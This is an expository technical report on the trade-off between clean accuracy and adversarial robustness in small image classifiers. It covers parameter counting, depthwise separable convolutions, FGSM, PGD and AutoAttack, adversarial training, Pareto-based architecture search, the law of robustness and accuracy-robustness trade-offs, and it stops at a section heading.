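# Clean Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness in Small Neural Networks, and What Architecture Search Adds

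## Small networks, adversarial attacks and the terms of the trade-off

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class; its answer is the class with the highest score. Phones, cameras and microcontrollers often run such classifiers locally, and their memory, processor and battery limit how large the network can be. An attacker can often make a classifier of any size give a wrong answer by changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures. It lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and small networks gain less from it than large ones.

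A designer therefore has to balance accuracy on ordinary pictures, accuracy under attack, and network size. Architecture search, in which a program chooses a network's layers and widths, is one way to look for a good balance. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, because training on it takes little enough computation to repeat many times.

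### How to count the size of a network

A compact network is small enough for a phone or embedded device. In this report, that means about ten thousand to a few million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of which are weights. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a family of Google classifiers for phones, whose standard member has 4.2 million parameters. *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a competing design in four sizes, from 1.4 to 7.4 million parameters.

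The parameter count determines how much storage a network needs. The number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each one multiplication and one addition, measures the arithmetic needed to classify one picture. Latency is the time a particular device takes to classify one picture. Papers also report floating-point operations (FLOPs), but they define the term differently. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of architecture search for small devices, puts FLOPs at roughly twice the MACs, while Ma and colleagues use "FLOPs" to mean MACs, so the FLOPs that two papers report for the same network can differ by a factor of about two.

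A network's parameter count does not determine its MACs, because a convolution, the basic layer of these networks, slides a small filter across the picture and reuses the same weights at every position. A larger picture therefore requires more arithmetic but no extra weights. Howard and colleagues shrank the input of their standard network from 224 to 128 pixels a side. The parameter count stayed at 4.2 million, while MACs fell from 569 million to 186 million and accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, fell from 70.6% to 64.4%. The last layer of the same network uses each weight only once per picture, so it holds 24% of the parameters but does less than 0.2% of the arithmetic.

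MACs can be a poor guide to latency for less obvious reasons, and Ma and colleagues measured the effects of several on a desktop graphics card (a GTX 1080Ti) and a phone chip (a Snapdragon 810). One is memory traffic. A layer with 1×1 filters that turns c₁ input channels into c₂ output channels on a grid of h×w positions performs hwc₁c₂ multiply-adds, but it has to read and write hw(c₁ + c₂) + c₁c₂ numbers. For a fixed number of multiply-adds, memory traffic is smallest when c₁ = c₂. Changing the ratio of channels from 1:1 to 1:12 without changing the amount of arithmetic cut the speed from 1,480 to 748 batches per second on the graphics card, and from 76.2 to 57.6 pictures per second on the phone chip.

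Parallelism also affects speed, but by different amounts on the two devices. Replacing one operation with four smaller ones in sequence, again at constant arithmetic, made the narrowest test network about three times slower on the graphics card but less than 5% slower on the phone chip. So no formula based on MACs alone will rank networks correctly by speed on every device. Ranking them requires timing each network on the target hardware, or at least timing each type of layer once and adding up the times, which Gambella and colleagues describe as a common shortcut in architecture search.

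### Depthwise separable convolution

MobileNet and ShuffleNet are small mainly because they replace standard convolutions with a kind that needs fewer weights. A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers. A standard 3×3 convolution from 96 channels to 96 channels has a separate 3×3 filter for each pair of input and output channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 96 × 96 = 82,944 weights.

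The depthwise separable version does the work in two steps. The depthwise step applies a single 3×3 filter to each input channel: 3 × 3 × 96 = 864 weights. The pointwise step is a 1×1 convolution, in which every output channel is a weighted sum of the 96 filtered channels at the same position: 96 × 96 = 9,216 weights. The total is 10,080, about 12% of the original. Howard and colleagues give the general ratio for N output channels and filters of side D as

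1/N + 1/D²

which for this layer is 1/96 + 1/9. The MACs shrink by the same ratio, since both versions repeat their weights at every position. On a 16×16 grid, the standard layer needs 21.2 million and the separable one 2.6 million. *MobileNetV2* (2018), which describes the successor to the original design, keeps the 3×3 version and puts the saving in computation at eight to nine times.

Separable layers are less flexible than standard ones. All 96 outputs of the separable layer share one spatial filter per input channel, whereas a standard layer can use a different filter for each pair of input and output channels. This restriction lowered accuracy on unmodified images only slightly. When Howard and colleagues built MobileNet both ways, the version with full convolutions reached 71.7% on ImageNet with 29.3 million parameters and 4,866 million multiply-adds, while the separable version reached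 70.6% with 4.2 million parameters and 569 million multiply-adds.

ShuffleNet V2 uses even fewer weights because each basic unit convolves only half of its input channels and passes the other half through unchanged. The convolved half goes through a pointwise, a 3×3 depthwise and a second pointwise convolution. The unit then joins the halves and shuffles the order of the channels so that the next unit mixes them. With 96 channels, each half has 48, and the three convolutions need 2,304 + 432 + 2,304 = 5,040 weights, half as many as the single separable layer above. The time saved is smaller than these counts suggest, because a depthwise convolution moves a lot of data for very little arithmetic.

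### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly in order to make a classifier wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a definition precise enough to test against. Let g_k(x) be the score that the network gives to class k, and let x be a picture that it correctly assigns to class c. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a second picture z is an adversarial example for x if

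arg maxₖ g_k(z) ≠ c, ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and every pixel value of z lies between 0 and 1.

The middle condition uses the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10. That is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, so a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Other norms are possible, such as one that limits the total squared change, and a network that resists one kind of attack may not resist another.

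Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, and at ε = 8/255 the score changes as much as if about 96 average inputs had switched from fully dark to fully bright. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier of the time, with a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

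### FGSM and PGD

The linear picture leads directly to an attack. Training a network means changing its weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the network gives the true class y a low probability. An attacker can hold the weights still and change the picture to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

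The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM then moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible perturbation. The method relies on the gradient at the original picture staying accurate up to the edge of the budget, which is often not the case.

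Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Starting from a random point within the budget, each step computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection: it moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. The values must also stay within the range of a real image, 0 to 255 for an 8-bit file, and attacks enforce this by clipping, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Here is one step for three pixel values, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale:

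| Original value | Value before the step | Sign of gradient | After adding the step | After projection and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 195 | + | 197 | 197 |
| 120 | 127 | + | 129 | 128 (edge of the budget) |
| 3 | 1 | − | −1 | 0 (edge of the pixel range) |

Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps when training on CIFAR-10 and up to twenty when testing.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

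Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A picture that the network gets wrong without an attack counts as a failure in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is measured under a stated attack. A failed attack shows only that this attack found no adversarial example, so every reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

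PGD can also fail badly, which Croce and Hein traced to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1 in computer arithmetic, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers, so the network can look robust when it isn't. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests kept 79.67% accuracy against a gradient attack on cross-entropy, but only 40.22% once they added other attacks.

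Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. It begins with a large step and halves it when progress stalls, then restarts from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this is the gap between the true class's score and the best rival's, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with a minus sign in front. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
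- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's scores and needs no gradient, with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

A picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models with no random component and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. A model released by Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack then became the usual test of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test, and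 its result is still an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over pictures x with their labels y, and δ is the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most harmful δ for fixed weights, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights for which even that δ does little harm. In practice, for each small batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the perturbed batch as if it were ordinary data. With seven PGD steps, each batch takes about eight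 gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation could fool the network. PGD only approximates the maximum, so it gives no such guarantee. In experiments, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture and kept reaching nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The three-point correction from AutoAttack fits that conjecture fairly well for their own model.

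Adversarial training can fail if the attack used to generate the training examples is too weak. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM pictures, and on handwritten digits they cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM alone overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness to PGD.

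### Comparing networks on several measures

Once there are several measures, "better" needs a definition. Vo and Luong (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search via Pareto Dominance-based Novelty Search*, state the usual one. Write every objective so that lower is better: clean error, robust error, parameter count. Network x Pareto-dominates network y if

fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every objective i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j.

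Suppose network A has 85% clean accuracy, 45% robust accuracy and 2.0 million parameters, and network B has 84%, 45% and 2.2 million. A dominates B, so nobody would have a reason to pick B. Network C has 81%, 47% and 2.0 million. Neither A nor C dominates the other, and the choice between them depends on how much harm an attack would do to the user. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. (Vo and Luong call the networks the Pareto set and their objective values the front, but many papers use "front" for both.) If the robust accuracies come from a weak attack, a candidate may be on the front by mistake.

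Architecture search tries to find such a front automatically. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide the search into three parts. The first is the search space, the set of networks the program may consider, such as every chain of 20 layers in which each layer takes one of four operations and one of three widths. Even that modest space contains 12²⁰ networks, about 4 × 10²¹. Many searches reduce the number of candidates by designing one small block, or cell, and stacking copies of it. The second part is the search strategy, which determines which candidates to try next. Researchers use random sampling, evolution and reinforcement learning for this.

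The third part, performance estimation, scores each candidate. The most direct method is to train every candidate in full, but this takes a great deal of computation. An early and influential search in 2017 used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks to optimize clean accuracy alone. Many later methods therefore avoid full training, for instance by sharing the weights of one large supernet among candidates. Scoring robustness fairly takes still more computation because each candidate must be adversarially trained and then attacked.

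## Why small networks are harder to make robust

Researchers claim that small networks without any defence break more easily than large ones, and that adversarial training works less well on small networks. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. In the clearest comparison on CIFAR-10, though, the smaller network was somewhat unexpectedly further behind in clean accuracy than in robust accuracy. It had about a hundredth as many weights as the larger one, and its clean accuracy was eight percentage points lower, while its robust accuracy was only two points lower.

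Both claims are about capacity, or how complex a function a network can represent. Nobody can measure capacity directly, so experimenters vary layer width or parameter count as a proxy.

### Size without a defence

Mądry and colleagues compared two versions of a residual network (ResNet), a common design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The wide version has ten times as many filters in nearly every layer. Most of its layers therefore have about a hundred times the weights, because both the input and output channels increase tenfold. Based on the layer widths, the narrow network has roughly 0.46 million weights, well inside the compact range, and the wide one has roughly 46 million.

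After ordinary training, the narrow network had a clean accuracy of 92.7% and the wide one 95.2%. At ε = 8/255, their accuracy fell to 27.5% and 32.7% under FGSM, and to 0.8% and 3.5% under PGD. The wide network did better each time, but its accuracy under PGD was still too low to be useful.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, varied network size more finely. They took Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with roughly 24 million parameters, and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. Clean accuracy rose with ρ, so they measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones, where a ratio of 1 would mean the attack does no harm. Without adversarial training, the ratio peaked at an intermediate width. They tentatively suggested that networks become more robust as they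 grow, until they are large enough to overfit.

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) pointed out that it would matter a great deal for embedded devices if small networks were the most vulnerable. The paper tested this on segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of a picture. E-Net has 1.5 MB of weights, or about 0.4 million 32-bit numbers, while ICNet has 30.1 MB and Dilated-Net has 512.6 MB. On street scenes, the attacks reduced the scores of all three by about the same proportion. Dilated-Net did better than both lightweight networks only against one-step attacks with a budget of at least 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. An extra module that raised Dilated-Net's accuracy on clean pictures made it slightly less robust.

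This is decent evidence that a small network need not be unusually fragile, but it is not a clean test of size. E-Net and Dilated-Net differ in almost every way, and the two lightweight networks rely heavily on residual connections. In the same study, segmentation networks built on a ResNet were more robust than versions built on VGG, an older design without such connections. Arnab and colleagues concluded that one cannot compare capacity across different designs. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so the result does not show how well small networks respond to that training.

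A finding in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) complicates the idea that small networks are harder to make robust. They used ordinary training on networks with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and varied only the number of filters. For each network, they measured the share of correctly classified test images that it still classified correctly under attack. That share rose with width under FGSM and PGD, but the benefit disappeared under the Carlini-Wagner attack. This attack searches for a perturbation with a small total squared change, using the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes instead of the training loss.

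Sun and colleagues also found that the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shrank as the networks got wider, and they took this to be why gradient attacks did worse. But FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a smaller gradient weakens them only if it is small enough to round to zero, as can happen in very confident networks. The comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack also changes both the attack method and the type of limit, because Carlini-Wagner limits the total squared change while the other attacks limit the change to each pixel. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust any advantage of width that appears only under FGSM or PGD in networks without a defence.

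These experiments give little support to the idea that small networks are especially vulnerable when undefended. A strong attack breaks undefended networks of every size, and the remaining differences depend on the attack and the network's design.

### Size under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues trained the same narrow and wide networks on FGSM pictures and on PGD pictures. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

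| Trained on | Narrow, clean | Narrow, FGSM | Narrow, PGD | Wide, clean | Wide, FGSM | Wide, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM pictures | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD pictures | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The high FGSM accuracy in the middle row is not evidence of robustness. The wide network scored higher on FGSM pictures (95.1%) than on clean ones (90.3%), although an effective attack should not raise accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label in a single predictable step, so the perturbation contains information about the label, which the network learns to use. Extra width made the CIFAR-10 network better at this but no better against PGD.

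In the bottom row, PGD training raised robust accuracy by about the same amount in both networks, 42.9 points in the narrow one and 42.3 points in the wide one. But clean accuracy fell more in the narrow network, by 13.3 points compared with 7.9 points in the wide one. The wide network's clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher than the narrow network's under ordinary training and 7.9 points higher under PGD training.

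On the attacked training pictures, the narrow network finished with an average loss of 1.11, which corresponds to giving the true class a probability of about 33%. The wide network finished at 0.0218, or about 98%. So the narrow network could not fit the attacked pictures even in training. The wide one fitted them almost perfectly but got fewer than half of the attacked test pictures right, so most of what it learned about resisting attacks did not carry over to new pictures. Capacity clearly limited the narrow network, while something else, probably the amount of training data, limited the wide one.

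The 2.1-point gap in robust accuracy is also small compared with the measurement error. A three-point correction to one of the two networks, like the one AutoAttack made to Mądry's released model, could close the gap or more than double it. The difference in clean accuracy is the more reliable result because it does not depend on any attack.

Still smaller networks can fail altogether under PGD training. Mądry and colleagues ran a second series on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They started from a network with 2 filters in the first convolutional layer, 4 in the second and 64 units in a fully connected layer, about 13,000 weights in all, and repeatedly doubled the width of every layer, up to 16 times the original. Even the smallest networks could become accurate with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every picture the same class, which is right about one time in ten.

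The digit series used a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, so the size at which training collapsed does not transfer to CIFAR-10. The narrow CIFAR-10 network, with 0.46 million weights, did learn something useful. Still, the digit series shows that a network can have enough capacity for the ordinary task and fail to learn the robust version.

Kurakin and colleagues found a steadier trend in their scaled Inception networks. With adversarial training, the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy kept rising as the filters increased, and at twice the normal width it approached 1 for one-step attacks. A separate comparison of depth pointed the same way:

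| Inception v3 | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | One-step attack at ε = 8/255, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.4% | 77.6% | 74.5% |
| Two extra blocks | 78.7% | 78.1% | 75.6% |

The larger network again lost less clean accuracy, though by a much smaller margin than on CIFAR-10.

By later standards this is weak evidence of robustness. The training used only one-step attacks, which targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability to avoid label leaking. An iterative version of the attack at ε = 8/255 cut the standard network's accuracy to 3.0%. Against iterative attacks, the ratio still tended to rise with width, with exceptions, but never came close to 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, saw no benefit, and suggested that such training might require much larger networks. A year later, Mądry and colleagues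 showed that PGD training worked on CIFAR-10, even in a network with a hundredth as many weights as their largest.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports an exception to this trend. Its low-capacity CIFAR-10 network was more robust than the defence of Mądry and colleagues against medium and large attacks that limit how many input values change but not how far each one moves. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against small changes to every pixel, not against this kind of attack. Under the max norm, where the comparison is fair, the paper claims only that the small network was competitive. This suggests that a large network's advantage can be specific to the attack it was trained on.

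### Why a robust boundary is more complex

A network classifies a training picture correctly if it gives the right answer at one point, but to classify the picture robustly, it must give that answer everywhere within the budget around the point. Under the max norm, this region is a small cube with sides of length 2ε. Mądry and colleagues argued that separating cubes can require a much more complicated boundary than separating points.

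A case with two inputs, u and v, shows how this happens. Class A has examples at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one at (2, 1). The straight line v = 0.5 separates them. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.6, each example can move anywhere within a square around it. The A squares reach up to v = 0.6 and the B square reaches down to v = 0.4, so the line cuts through all three. No other straight line separates the classes, because the B square overlaps the region between the two A squares.

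The three squares do not overlap each other, though, so a robust classifier exists. One is

f(u, v) = v − 0.5 · |u − 2|

which assigns B when f is positive. Its boundary is a V that passes beneath the B square and above both A squares. A linear classifier needs no hidden units. This one needs two of the usual kind (ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero), because |u − 2| is ReLU(u − 2) + ReLU(2 − u).

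A network that lacks those two units cannot protect all of the squares. It might protect both A examples but get B wrong, which lowers its clean accuracy too. The CIFAR-10 table shows the same pattern: the narrow network achieved nearly the same robust accuracy by giving up accuracy on ordinary pictures. The example shows that robustness can require extra capacity, but not how much extra real photographs require.

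### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke put a number on the extra capacity in 2021, in a theorem that they called a universal law of robustness. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the steepest slope it has anywhere:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(z)| / ‖x − z‖ over all pairs of inputs x and z

Suppose there are n training examples, each input consists of d numbers, and f belongs to a family of functions with p parameters. If f fits the training labels more closely than the noise in those labels should allow, then with high probability

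Lip(f) ≳ √(nd / p)

where the sign ≳ leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the noise. About n parameters are enough to memorize n labels. Keeping the slope bounded while doing so takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The labels must contain some real noise. The network's parameters must not be astronomically large, and a small change in them must produce only a small change in the function. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example, satisfy this condition.

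The proof relies mainly on isoperimetry, which implies that a function with slope at most L typically differs from its average by only about L/√d, so in high dimensions it is nearly constant on the data. The chance that one fixed function of this kind matches the noise in n labels is about exp(−nd/L²), again leaving out constants. A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the formula.

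CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training pictures with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. √(nd/p) is about 8.8 for a network with p = 2 million parameters and about 1.8 for one with 46 million. The formula leaves out constants, so neither number means much alone, but the lower limit on the slope is nearly five times higher for the smaller network.

This result does not predict robust accuracy. The theorem covers functions that fit their training labels very closely, and the narrow network of Mądry and colleagues, with its loss of 1.11, was far from doing so on attacked pictures. A small network can keep its slope low by fitting badly. The Lipschitz constant also measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from all the test pictures, while robust accuracy depends on whether the answer changes near them.

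The formula also uses Euclidean distance, while most CIFAR-10 attacks limit the largest change to any pixel. Nobody has established that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. If they vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, the number of parameters needed is correspondingly lower. The law gives only a minimum slope, so having nd parameters does not guarantee that a network is robust. The law supports the direction found in the capacity experiments but doesn't predict how many points of accuracy a phone-sized network should lose.

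### Small robust networks that training misses

PGD training may collapse on a small network because no robust setting of its weights exists, or because one exists and training fails to reach it. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that the second explanation is often right.

They illustrated the problem with a model that has a single weight θ and a single input x = 1, and whose loss is log(1 + exp(θx)). Ordinary training pushes θ below zero, where the loss falls towards nothing. An attacker can replace x by any value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The loss after the worst such change is:

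| θ | No attack | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

At ε = 0.6, the attacker can only shrink the input to 0.4, so a more negative weight still helps, though more slowly. At ε = 1.2, the attacker can turn the input into −0.2, so any negative weight is worse than zero, and a positive weight is worse still. The best choice is then θ = 0, a model that ignores its input. Liu and colleagues proved that the same happens to linear classifiers with three or more classes once ε passes some threshold.

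The proof does not extend to deep networks, but these usually start with weights close to zero, where the trap lies. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 weight updates of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At larger budgets, the gradients were smaller and the weights stayed near their starting values for longer.

Late in training the trouble is the reverse, because the gradients stay large and erratic. Liu and colleagues derived a limit on how much the gradient of the adversarial loss can differ between two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

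‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ a · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε · b

Here a measures how quickly the gradient changes with the weights, and b measures how quickly it changes with the picture. In ordinary training ε is zero, so nearly identical weights have nearly identical gradients. In adversarial training the term 2εb remains however close the weights are. A tiny change in the weights can move the most harmful picture from one end of the budget to the other, making the gradient jump. In the one-weight model this happens at θ = 0, where the slope jumps by exactly ε.

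In a narrow network, all the ReLU units in a layer can also die during training. A unit is dead if its output is zero for every training picture. Small perturbations do not affect a dead unit, so adversarial training tends to produce more of them. If a whole layer dies, later layers no longer receive any information about the picture, and earlier layers no longer receive a gradient. The network then gives the same answer for every picture and cannot recover.

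A wide layer is less likely to die completely than a narrow one. If each unit died independently with a probability of one half, a layer of 4 units would die completely one time in 16, and a layer of 64 practically never. Real units do not die independently, but Liu and colleagues found dead layers more often in smaller networks. The smallest digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues had only two filters in its first layer, so a dead layer may well explain why it always predicted the same class.

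Their remedy was to start training with a small budget and raise it gradually. At epoch d (an epoch is one pass through the training set) of a warm-up lasting D epochs, the linear version uses

ε(d) = (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D + ε_min

and the cosine version replaces d/D by ½(1 − cos(πd/D)), which starts more slowly. Both cap ε at the target value. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set ε_min = 0, ε_max = 16/255 and the target at 8/255. A quarter of the way through, the linear schedule has reached 4/255 and the cosine schedule about 2.3/255. Both reach the target halfway through and stay there.

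They tested the schedules on a VGG network and a ResNet-18. Both are compact, with about 3.7 million and 2.8 million weights at the widths they used. Each robust accuracy below is the lower of two Auto-PGD results, one for each of its two losses.

| Network | Budget during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Constant | 71.8% | 41.4% |
| VGG | Linear warm-up | 76.4% | 41.6% |
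| ResNet-18 | Constant | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Linear warm-up | 81.5% | 44.3% |

Warm-up therefore helped both networks. The VGG gained almost five points of clean accuracy, while its robust accuracy hardly changed. The ResNet gained almost no clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy rose by 1.6 points, far more than the variation between runs. With the cosine schedule, the VGG did slightly worse than with a constant budget under one of the two Auto-PGD losses, so Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the schedules beat a constant budget in all cases.

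Restarting the schedule twice during training and averaging the predictions of the three resulting networks gave a larger improvement. This raised the ResNet's robust accuracy to about 49% even with a constant budget, but lowered its clean accuracy by two points. Training takes no longer, but a phone would have to store and run three networks instead of one.

These results show that a better schedule can improve compact networks that already train successfully. The evidence that warm-up also lets much smaller networks learn consists of the dead layers and an indirect argument. Other researchers had produced small robust networks by pruning large ones, so good weights must exist at that size. Raising ε gradually adds little computation, so it is practical to try whenever a small network fails under PGD training. Comparing small architectures at a constant ε risks rejecting some that could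 have learned with a gradual increase.

In the same table, at a constant budget, the ResNet had a quarter fewer weights than the VGG, but its clean accuracy was almost ten points higher and its robust accuracy was slightly higher. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy under PGD training by increasing the number of weights a hundredfold. Liu and colleagues trained the VGG and the ResNet with different optimizers, so architecture may not account for the whole difference. They concluded that the best architecture for robustness is not necessarily the best for clean accuracy, and they left the search for such architectures to future work.

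## What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

Limited capacity explains only part of the clean accuracy that networks lose in adversarial training, since even the wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points. Some researchers think accuracy and robustness conflict in the data itself, while others blame the training methods. Even if the training methods are to blame, a compact network may still face a conflict, because it may be unable to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

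### Features that predict well but break easily

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

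Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 2/√d = 0.02. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all the weak features has the same mean, ηy, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d = 0.01. The mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.04 can move the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy. Their average is then correct with probability Φ(−2) = 2.3%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.04 cannot reverse its sign. (This holds whenever 2η is below 1, which here means d above 16.)

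| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a change of 2η per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Most accurate combination of all features | 99.2% | below 10% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against such an attacker. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore cannot exceed 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy cannot exceed 76%.

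The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong and weak features disagree. If the attacker shifts only the weak features, the strong feature still indicates the true class y in 95% of cases, while the weak features look exactly as if they came from −y. Clean inputs from class −y look the same in the 5% of cases where their strong feature is wrong. Let q be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature on such inputs. Doing so adds 0.95q to its robust accuracy and 0.05q to its clean error, a ratio of 19 to 1. When all the features agree, the ratio is much lower.

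More training data cannot remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. Adversarial training can still improve robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with a slightly larger η, a linear support vector machine has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, both equal the accuracy of the strong feature. The lost clean accuracy came from features that the attacker could reverse.

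Linear classifiers of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, but adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on just the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

### The objection from class separation

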